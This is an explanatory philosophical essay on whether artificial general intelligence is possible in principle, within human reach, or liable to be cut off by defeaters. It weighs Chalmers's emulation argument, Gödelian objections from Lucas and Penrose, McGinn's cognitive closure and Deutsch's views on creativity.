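# Could artificial general intelligence be possible but beyond human ability, or could humanity die out before building it?

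## What is the difference between a machine that cannot exist and one that people cannot build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, including reasoning, planning, using language, learning new things and remembering what it learns. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002, when most of their field had settled for programs that did one thing well, such as recognising speech. Several companies now name AGI as their goal. Some executives think the industry has already reached it, but many researchers disagree.

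There are three reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) might never appear. It might be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. It might be possible but too hard for human beings, whose brains, money and time are limited. Or people might be able to build it, but a war, a plague or a law could stop them first. People who predict that AGI "will never happen" often don't make clear which of these they mean. Evidence for one is mostly useless for judging the others, since a theorem about computation, for example, doesn't help anyone estimate the risk of a pandemic.

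### What the machine has to do, and whether it has to feel

The definition above sets the bar by performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar bar, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tries to measure it. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a model of the human mind that psychologists developed from over a century of test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. It leaves out motor skill and touch. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are old by now, but the results show that a definition based on performance can be turned into tests.

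OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society happens to reward. Other critics reject the comparison with humans altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, since people differ greatly and nobody has agreed on which tasks to include or what resources to allow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human cognition is not general.

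These are fair complaints against anyone who wants to name the day AGI arrives. They matter much less to whether AGI could exist, because a vague boundary still has clear cases on either side. A pocket calculator meets none of the definitions, while a machine that could do whatever a competent adult can do at a desk would meet most of them.

A sentient system, or digital mind, is a computer system with subjective experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. This is different from AGI, but people confuse the two. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who finds that many people who now use the term "AGI" are really asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious.

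A machine could have general intelligence and feel nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for this in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He did so to set aside an objection from two other philosophers, John Searle and Ned Block, that a system might duplicate everything a person does and still lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers granted that this might be true, but replied that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

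An extreme case is a table that pairs every possible typed message with a suitable reply. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, raised it in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A large enough table could do any task that can be done by typing, and hardly anyone would suppose that it felt anything. Maudlin concludes that behaviour is the wrong test of intelligence, because it matters how the replies are produced. Those who agree with him can read "AGI" as "a machine that performs as though it were generally intelligent", and the question of whether anyone can build one stays the same.

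Sentience could also exist without general intelligence. Mice presumably feel pain, but they cannot do algebra. A computer system with a mouse's feelings and abilities would be a digital mind but far from AGI. Chalmers thinks that a machine that copied the brain's internal computational structure, and not merely its outputs, would be conscious too. But his view concerns only that kind of machine, so the definitions of AGI and a digital mind remain separate.

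### Five rungs

Several steps separate a logically consistent idea for a machine from a machine that actually exists, and a machine can fail at any of them.

The lowest standard is logical possibility, which requires only that a thing's description not contradict itself. A married bachelor fails this test, but a kettle that boils water without using any energy passes.

Unlike an ordinary electric kettle, though, that kettle is physically impossible because energy is conserved. Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, whether or not anybody could ever make it.

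The next question is whether a task is feasible with the computation available. Suppose a host with 30 guests and 30 chairs wants to find the best seating plan by checking them all. There are about 2.7 × 10³² arrangements. A computer that checked a billion every second would need some eight million billion years, roughly 600,000 times the age of the universe. The search breaks no law of physics, but it takes too many steps. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in theory but the number of steps grows so fast with the problem's size that nobody could ever carry them out. The host has shown only that one method is impractical, and a cleverer one might find a very good plan in seconds. To show that a task is intractable, one has to rule out every method.

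Maudlin's table has the same problem. To answer a single 200-character question typed on a keyboard with 30 symbols, the table needs more than 10²⁹⁵ entries, and the visible universe holds only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants that the table would be too big to make and calls this beside the point. That is true for an argument about what intelligence means, but the table's size is decisive when the question is what people can build.

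A thing is within human reach if people could make it with the minds, tools, time and resources they can get. Nobody in the year 1200 could have made a refrigerator. The physics was the same and the calculations are not hard, but people lacked the metalworking, the chemistry and the idea. What people can build grows as they gain knowledge and tools, so the claim that AGI is beyond human ability has to mean that people could never get what they would need to build it, not just that they can't build it yet.

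A machine reaches the top rung when someone actually builds it. A flat-pack bookcase still in its box, with all the screws and an owner who could put it together in an hour, does not exist as a bookcase until someone assembles it.

If AGI already exists, then it is possible and people can build it, which settles most of the argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun with the company's model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires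 the player to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The argument had begun before Astra. In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, two of them philosophers, argued in the journal *Nature* that AI systems were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, using a definition close to the one above. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. A similar dispute followed in November, after Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann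 hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

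LeCun's example is not ideal, because driving is partly a physical skill. But the unevenness he describes is real, and it is why the definition says "nearly all". The record so far is too patchy to establish that AGI exists, but much too strong for anyone to treat AGI as far-fetched.

### Why "possible in principle" is not enough

In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended the view that the mind is a set of computational organs shaped by natural selection. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote in his 2005 reply that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

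van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, put Fodor's line at the head of an attack on the AI industry. They are happy to grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that some algorithm exists which behaves as people do. Their complaint is that the field treats this theoretical possibility as practical feasibility, and then as inevitability. They go on to argue, with a result they call the Ingenia theorem, that finding such an algorithm by machine learning is intractable. One can reject the theorem and still accept the complaint. If brains are physical objects that follow physical laws, that is good evidence that a thinking machine is physically possible, and it leaves open whether anyone can find the design.

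The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Nobody knowing how to do a thing is weak evidence that nature forbids it.

### Capacities that go unused

The bookcase in the garage shows a different sort of gap, caused by what Chalmers calls a "defeater", which is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He argues that "absent defeaters", AI of at least human level will come before long, by which he means within centuries.

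The difference depends on what "capacity" means. On Chalmers's account, someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A capacity can therefore go unused for two reasons. One is missing or opposing motivation, since people may not want to build AGI, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. The other is unfavourable circumstances, such as those after a nuclear war or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology.

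Chalmers's definition of a defeater does not cover everything that could prevent AGI. If people are not clever enough to design the machine, that is not a defeater, because there was never a capacity for it to defeat. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a critique published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. Chalmers expressly rules out this reading, which would reduce the argument to the nearly empty claim that AGI will come unless something stops it.

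Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy generally agreed, when he discussed it with them, that the American government would not block the research because that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. This is a decent argument about one country acting alone, but it is weaker against an agreement among all the countries able to do the work. Even so, Chalmers doubted that any prevention could be sure to last forever, and only a permanent obstacle would keep AGI from ever being built. A war that set technology back a century would delay AGI, while human extinction would prevent people from building it unless they had already done so.

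As Chalmers admits, the line between lacking a capacity and having one that goes unused is not sharp. He writes in a footnote that resource limits might go on either side, and later in the same paper he lists them among the defeaters. Suppose AGI turned out to need more electricity than the world can generate. That could count as a lack of capacity or as a defeater. A workable rule is to ask whether people could ever have obtained the resource. If they could not, the machine was beyond human ability. If they could have, but a war destroyed the power stations or a government rationed the supply, the shortage was a defeater.

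### Putting numbers on it

The three reasons why AGI might never exist now fit into one line:

P(AGI is ever built) = P(possible) × P(within reach, given possible) × P(not cut off, given within reach)

"Possible" means that logic and the laws of nature allow the machine. "Within reach" means that people can get the computation and everything else they need to build it. "Not cut off" means that no defeater stops the work for good. There is no fourth factor because Chalmers defines a capacity as something that people will use unless a defeater prevents it.

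Here is the sum done once, with numbers that are pure invention. Let the chance that AGI is possible be 0.9, the chance that it is within reach if possible 0.6, and the chance that nothing cuts it off if it is within reach 0.8. Then

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432

or about 43%. The remaining 57% divides into a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, a 36% chance that it is possible but out of reach (0.9 × 0.4), and an 11% chance that people could have built it and something stopped them (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2). With these figures human limits would be the main worry. With others it might be extinction.

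A shortage of resources could be classed as either a limit on human ability or a defeater, and the choice does not distort the overall estimate as long as each obstacle is counted only once. Counting an energy shortage as both would make AGI look less likely than it is. The factors can also affect one another. If AGI takes centuries to build, it may still be within human ability, but there is more time for humanity to die out first.

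Suppose three people each put the chance of AGI at 10%. The first is sure that people could build it if it were possible, but thinks the brain probably depends on something non-physical that no machine could copy. The second accepts that physics allows AGI but thinks the design is too hard to find. The third expects a catastrophe or a permanent ban before anyone builds it. Because their reasons differ, different discoveries would change their minds. Chalmers asked opponents of his thesis about machines far beyond the human level to make clear where they think the argument fails. Someone who doubts AGI should likewise say which factor they think is low.

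Van Rooij and her colleagues set P(possible) high and argue only about whether the machine is within human reach. Searle and Block are often listed among AI's great sceptics, but they need not set any of the three factors low, because their objection is about whether the machine would have a mind. That objection belongs in a separate calculation for a sentient system, which has the same three factors but may have very different values. The overall probability can also be low without a strong objection to any one factor. Someone who sets all three at 0.8 gets 51%.

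P(possible) depends on whether general machine intelligence is possible. P(within reach) depends on the limits of human minds, whether people could build AGI without understanding it, whether the claimed proofs that the engineering cannot succeed are sound, and how much machines might help. P(not cut off) depends on how likely extinction is and whether it would come before AGI or before the first machine that can feel. General arguments about how civilisations end also bear on P(not cut off).

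## Is there good reason to think general machine intelligence is possible at all?

The main reason to think AGI is possible is that human brains already do everything the definition requires, and a brain seems to be an ordinary physical object. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on sugar and oxygen. If physical processes can produce general intelligence in a brain, it would be odd if they could never do so anywhere else.

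### The emulation argument

Chalmers turned this thought into an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. A brain emulation simulates a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the brain's behaviour, at least approximately. An emulation of an accountant could sometimes choose different words than she would, but it would have to be about as good as she is at preparing tax returns and making small talk.

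Chalmers supports the second premise by claiming that a simulation can follow the behaviour of the smallest physical parts as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's parts closely enough reproduces what the whole machine does. The third premise is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

The second premise also includes a timetable. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, doubted that people could emulate something as complex as the brain in the time allowed. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even if they are off by a thousand years, an emulation could still be possible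 in principle.

Each premise has opponents. The philosopher J.R. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thinking. Searle and Block object to the third premise, but they dispute only whether an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers also argues that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did so without foresight, but he treats this argument as secondary.

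### What a computer can simulate

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's rules on its tape. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

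The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure, such as long division, with unlimited paper and time. There are problems no Turing machine can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

This thesis is about procedures, and a brain might do something that no procedure captures. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a stronger version about physical objects, now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. According to this principle, a universal computer operating by "finite means" can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could really exist.

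A simulation is perfect in Deutsch's sense if no experiment could distinguish it from the original by comparing inputs and outputs. To operate by "finite means", a computer must work in steps that each take at least some minimum time, change only a finite part of itself in each step, and follow a rule for that change that can be written in a finite space. The minimum time excludes, for example, a computer that fits infinitely many steps into a minute by doubling its speed after each one.

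Turing's machine would not satisfy Deutsch's principle in a world that obeyed classical physics. A classical pendulum can hang at any of a continuous range of angles, and there are more of these angles than finite strings of symbols to label them. Deutsch argued that quantum theory removes this problem, and that a universal quantum computer would satisfy the principle as far as known physics goes. Such a computer is faster than a Turing machine at some tasks, but both can compute the same functions of whole numbers.

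If the principle is true, little more is needed to show that general machine intelligence is possible. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program would reproduce its behaviour, however the brain works.

But the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the same point in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, though their case against AGI is about whether anyone could obtain the necessary mathematical models. Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He described how a new theory might do this by predicting that a certain device can tell which programs will stop. Such a device involves no contradiction, and researchers could test the theory by running the programs on an ordinary computer and checking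 whether any of them stopped after the device had indicated that it never would.

The emulation argument can work without the full principle, because it requires only an approximate simulation of brains, not a simulation of every physical system. Brains work amid the constant random jostling of warm molecules, and people remain intelligent after a cup of coffee or a bad night's sleep, so intelligence can't depend on every molecule being in exactly the right place. Physics would rule out a computer emulation only if human thinking depended on a process that no computer can even approximate.

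### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose thought mathematics shows that no computer can match human thinking. They relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

Gödel showed how to take any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic and construct a sentence that amounts to "This system does not prove this sentence." He also showed that the system would contradict itself if it proved this sentence. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove it, so the sentence is true.

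Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so a formal system can represent everything the machine could ever prove.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the same holds for any other machine.

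Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra assumption produces a different machine, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would have one. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names any machine and Lucas then points to a sentence it cannot prove.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if a person's reasoning were such a system, she couldn't prove its consistency either. Lucas needs people to be able to see their own consistency, and he can't assume that when the question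 is whether people are machines.

Lucas tried to answer this objection, which other philosophers had raised. He wrote that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct themselves when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would be willing to assert anything. He also argued that people must assume they are consistent in order to think. But having to assume this doesn't mean they know it. Mathematicians can share a mistake for years. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and that Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was faulty.

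The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also pointed out that the formal system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. C.H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and that doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

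Penrose set out a subtler version in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. In this argument, reasoning is "sound" if it leads only to true conclusions:

1. Suppose that a formal system, F, captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", is sound too.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
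5. But since I am F and know it, my reasoning is now equivalent to F′. I both can and can't establish the sentence, which is a contradiction.

Penrose concluded that no formal system captures his reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument much more challenging than the older one, but he traced the contradiction to the claim in step 2 that I know I am sound. Someone who is certain of her own soundness will contradict herself when she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If she believed it, it would be false, and she would be unsound. Since she is certain that she is sound, she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it too.

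Her certainty alone causes the contradiction, whether or not she is a computer, so the contradiction gives Penrose no reason to reject the idea that F captures his reasoning. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt. Penrose's defence is that mathematicians correct their mistakes and are left with a core of "unassailable" truths. This doesn't help him, because Chalmers's argument is about that kind of certainty.

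Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, also rejects both men's arguments and holds, as Gödel did, that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine. In 1951 Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel privately favoured the first option, but the theorems are compatible with both.

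Even if Lucas's argument worked, it wouldn't rule out AGI. He admits that the question the machine can't answer is a niggling one, and that a machine might do better than people in nearly every other respect. AGI, as defined, requires no more than that. He also accepts that a sufficiently complicated construction might develop a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly. Lucas would then refuse to call it a machine, but he grants that there would be "two ways of bringing new minds into the world", one of which would be building them.

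Penrose's view also allows for an artificial mind. He thinks that the brain exploits a quantum process that no computer can simulate, perhaps in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to make much difference. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right about the biology, engineers could in principle build something that uses the same process, since AGI doesn't have to be a digital computer. An artificial heart has to physically pump blood, and an artificial mind might likewise have to reproduce a physical process rather than simulate it.

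### Skills that follow no rules

Dreyfus started from everyday skills such as riding a bicycle. People keep their balance without being able to state a rule for doing so, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. In the early 1970s, most AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that much of human intelligence doesn't work by such rules, so these programs would never reproduce it.

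He had a good case against those programs. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a connectionist one, a network of many simple units that learns as the connections between them grow stronger or weaker. People already build such networks, including today's language models. Training adjusted billions of numbers in these models until their outputs improved, and nobody wrote them rules for telling a joke. The computer underneath does follow rules of arithmetic, but the molecules in a cyclist's brain also follow the laws of chemistry, and that doesn't mean she is following rules for riding a bicycle.

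Among the commentators on Chalmers's paper, Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Francis Heylighen the body, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that a machine could have all three. Engineers could give it a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. That might take far more computing power, but it wouldn't make AGI impossible.

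### Minds above the Turing level

Mathematicians can define imaginary machines more powerful than Turing's, such as one that completes infinitely many steps and then outputs the result. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued against the idea that ordinary AI could lead to superintelligence, on the grounds that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it. He also argues that human beings are already above the Turing level and AI is confined to it, so AI can never match them.

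Chalmers thinks both arguments fail. In his first argument, Bringsjord treats a system's computational level as a measure of its intelligence. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, and so was Einstein. Ability varies hugely within that level, and there is no reason to think humans are near the top.

The theory of computation also doesn't rule out a Turing-level system creating something more powerful than itself, because the theory covers only what a system can do with its internal workings and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controls a robot arm can produce an oak tree by planting an acorn, which it couldn't do by calculation alone. In the same way, if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, a Turing-level machine might still build a device that uses them.

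The second argument depends on the claim that people are above the Turing level, which Bringsjord has elsewhere defended with arguments from Gödel's theorem. But if he is right and people are part of nature, some natural process gives them this power, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine. Bringsjord simply assumes that the resources for making AI are limited to the Turing level, which is strange, because he thinks people, including engineers, are above it.

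### Causes outside physics

Chalmers assumes in his replies to Penrose and Bringsjord that human intelligence comes from natural processes, which engineers could in principle use. Someone who believes, as René Descartes did, that a non-physical mind steers the brain can reject that assumption. On this view, even a perfect copy of the brain's physical workings would leave out part of what makes people behave intelligently. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most important remaining objection.

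Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is not physical. But a non-physical consciousness that had no effect on behaviour would make no difference to AGI. The objection requires something non-physical that affects behaviour in ways no machine could reproduce, and he sees little evidence for this. Even if the mind regularly pushed certain neurons in certain circumstances, an emulation could include the same push without its cause. If minds are non-physical, babies somehow acquire them, and artificial brains might too, though nobody knows whether they would.

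If non-physical causes affected the brain, we would expect neurons to sometimes fire for no physical reason. Neuroscientists have found no good evidence of this, although they have never tracked a whole human brain closely enough to rule it out. Chalmers thinks the evidence so far favours a mechanical brain but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

### From possible to buildable

Despite these objections, the case that general machine intelligence is possible in principle remains strong. Anyone who denies this must hold that human performance depends on something no artificial system could reproduce or replace, and nobody has produced good evidence of such a thing. P(possible) should therefore be high, though not quite 1.

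Even if Deutsch's principle is true, it doesn't identify the program that would reproduce a person's behaviour, limit how long that program would take to run, or guarantee that anyone could measure a brain well enough to write it.

In 2010, Chalmers was confident that AI was possible but believed that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better than even and acknowledged that every approach so far had proved surprisingly difficult. Even if the emulation argument is sound, the design might be too hard for any human to find, and only a much cleverer species might be able to build the machine.

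## Could human minds be too limited to design a general intelligence?

Human minds might be too limited to design a general intelligence, just as a dog's mind is too limited to learn calculus, however patient its teacher.

Such a limit differs from a shortage of memory or time. Someone who can't remember a long list can write it down, but a notebook wouldn't help a dog learn calculus, because a dog can't form the concepts. Anyone who thinks AGI is permanently beyond human minds therefore has to show either that people can't acquire the necessary concepts, or that the work takes more memory and time than notebooks, colleagues and computers could ever provide.

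### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are cognitively closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons are real. McGinn regards minds as biological products, like bodies, with their own strengths and blind spots, and sees no reason to assume that the human mind is an exception. He asks readers to imagine someone claiming that everything was knowable to Cro-Magnon man.

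McGinn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with a similar idea. In his 1975 book *Reflections on Language*, Chomsky separated "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which systematically elude them. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says the astronomer Martin Rees holds a version of this view about physics. On this view, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes don't, extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people never could, even with extra hardware attached to their brains.

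It is hard to deny that such limits are possible. Showing that a particular subject lies beyond them is much harder, and McGinn tries to do so for only one, how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. People can look for this property by introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection they learn what pain is like, but not how it depends on neurons. When they study the brain, they perceive things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that theories based on such observations only add more things of the same general kind. People arrived at the idea of molecules, for example, by imagining very small objects. He concludes that neither method leads to the property. He adds that greater intelligence wouldn't help our descendants as long as they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

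Other philosophers have attacked this argument. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, claims that McGinn's reasons for thinking people can't find the solution conflict with his belief that a natural solution exists. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, calls cognitive closure an intuition rather than an argument and thinks it fits poorly with intellectual history.

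Even if McGinn is right, his argument is about consciousness, and AGI only has to perform tasks. One of his premises suggests that humans can understand how the brain performs them. He holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, and that scientists never need to mention consciousness to explain what they observe in the brain. Speaking and typing are physical events, so the methods he considers hopeless for explaining consciousness should work for explaining how an accountant's brain produces a tax return. Engineers might build a machine that does everything the accountant does without ever finding out whether it feels anything.

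Closure would threaten AGI more directly if it applied to behaviour. McGinn mentions in a footnote Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of human behaviour might necessarily be mysterious to human investigators. According to Jerry Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, McGinn also thinks that the trouble with consciousness spreads to intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. If so, people may never fully understand what makes a thought about Paris. But this would stop them from building AGI only if they needed a theory of intentionality to build it, and they have already built machines that can plan a trip to Paris without one.

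### Writing, instruments and colleagues

McGinn concedes that instruments can reveal what the unaided senses can't. Discoveries made with instruments have proved confident pessimists wrong before. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within 25 years Gustav Kirchhoff had identified sodium in the sun from dark lines in its light. McGinn himself gives the example of the philosopher John Locke, who believed that the true science of matter was forever beyond human understanding. McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

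Writing makes up for poor memory. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters. By Landauer's estimate, an adult couldn't memorise even a quarter of the genome, but all of it fits on a cheap memory stick.

Research teams can also do work that is too big for any one person. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the theorem that classifies all the "finite simple groups", the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The proof is more than 10,000 pages long, and few people, if any, have understood every page.

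McGinn could reply that a thousand armadillos are no better at arithmetic than one. If people were closed to the theory of intelligence in the same way, hiring more researchers would indeed be useless. But people can invent concepts and teach them to others. Roman engineers had no idea of a computer program, though their brains were much like ours, and today many children write programs at school. Some theories may still be impossible to teach to people. But if nobody understands something yet, that is poor evidence that nobody ever could, especially in a field as young as AI.

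### Deutsch on creativity

Deutsch thinks human understanding has no such boundary. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at theories rather than derive them from evidence, then use criticism and experiments to eliminate bad guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that AGI should have the same freedom to conjecture.

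In Patel's interview, he argues from the universality of computation. A brain can run any program, given enough time and memory. Human hardware therefore differs from an alien's or an AGI's only in speed and memory, and technology can add both. If aliens had a special organ for understanding some concept, it would still be a kind of computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals could do its job in a human brain.

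But a person can run a program without understanding it. A clerk with a pencil could work through an alien physicist's program line by line and write down the correct answers with no idea what they meant. Deutsch could reply that new software in the clerk's brain would let the clerk understand. In the same interview, though, he guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If apes are capable of quantum mechanics in that sense, then we can infer little about what people can do with the brains they have from the fact that they are capable of everything in the same sense.

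Time matters too. A clerk completing one step a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would get through 360 million steps in a 50-year career. A laptop does that many in less than a second. Ordinary computers already do such work for people, but Deutsch would speed up thought itself by using the technology of a computer that thinks faster than a brain. People can't use such a computer to help them build the first thinking machine. Patel also doubts that human memory and speed are as easy to expand as Deutsch assumes.

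If people have no built-in limit, something else must explain why they had not built AGI when Deutsch wrote "Creative Blocks" (published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School, 2012). He claimed that the field had made no progress at all in six decades because it had the wrong philosophy. He argued that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody could program this ability without a theory of how it works.

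A passage from the full essay, quoted in *Creative blocks* on the forum LessWrong, adds that programmers can't specify this ability the way they specify everything else a program does. They can state the correct output for every input to a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not for a program meant to discover a new theory of physics, because they would already need to have the theory. But programmers can sometimes specify how to recognise a good answer without knowing it in advance. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody had thought of when the checker was written. Good explanations in science are harder to check automatically, so Deutsch's point is stronger there.

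Deutsch's claim about progress was doubtful even then. A reader in another LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, cited probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, as an important advance. The claim looks much weaker now that an AI system has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though there is still no agreed theory of creativity. Deutsch could still be right that current systems lack something that AGI needs.

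He also thought a single idea might be all that was missing. He reasoned that people have this kind of creativity and apes don't, so the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information for it. This inference is hasty because those differences are a small change to an ape's brain, and engineers don't start with such a brain. In the same way, nobody could reconstruct a thousand-page contract from a one-page amendment, even one that transformed it.

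### Does the designer need complete self-knowledge?

De Léon (1995) observes in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem* that in every discipline that studies the mind, what is studied is the same kind of thing as what studies it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander saw this as an obstacle to designing a system more intelligent than people. In his commentary on Chalmers's paper about superintelligence, he argued that the designers would need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete cognitive psychology.

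Chalmers replied that engineers might be able to emulate a brain without much theoretical understanding, and then learn how it works by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning could also produce intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

Even if designers did need a complete description of the mind, they might be able to have one. The description wouldn't have to be inside anyone's head, so it could exist even if a mind containing a full description of itself would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Different specialists could each understand a part of it, as the mathematicians did with their 10,000 pages.

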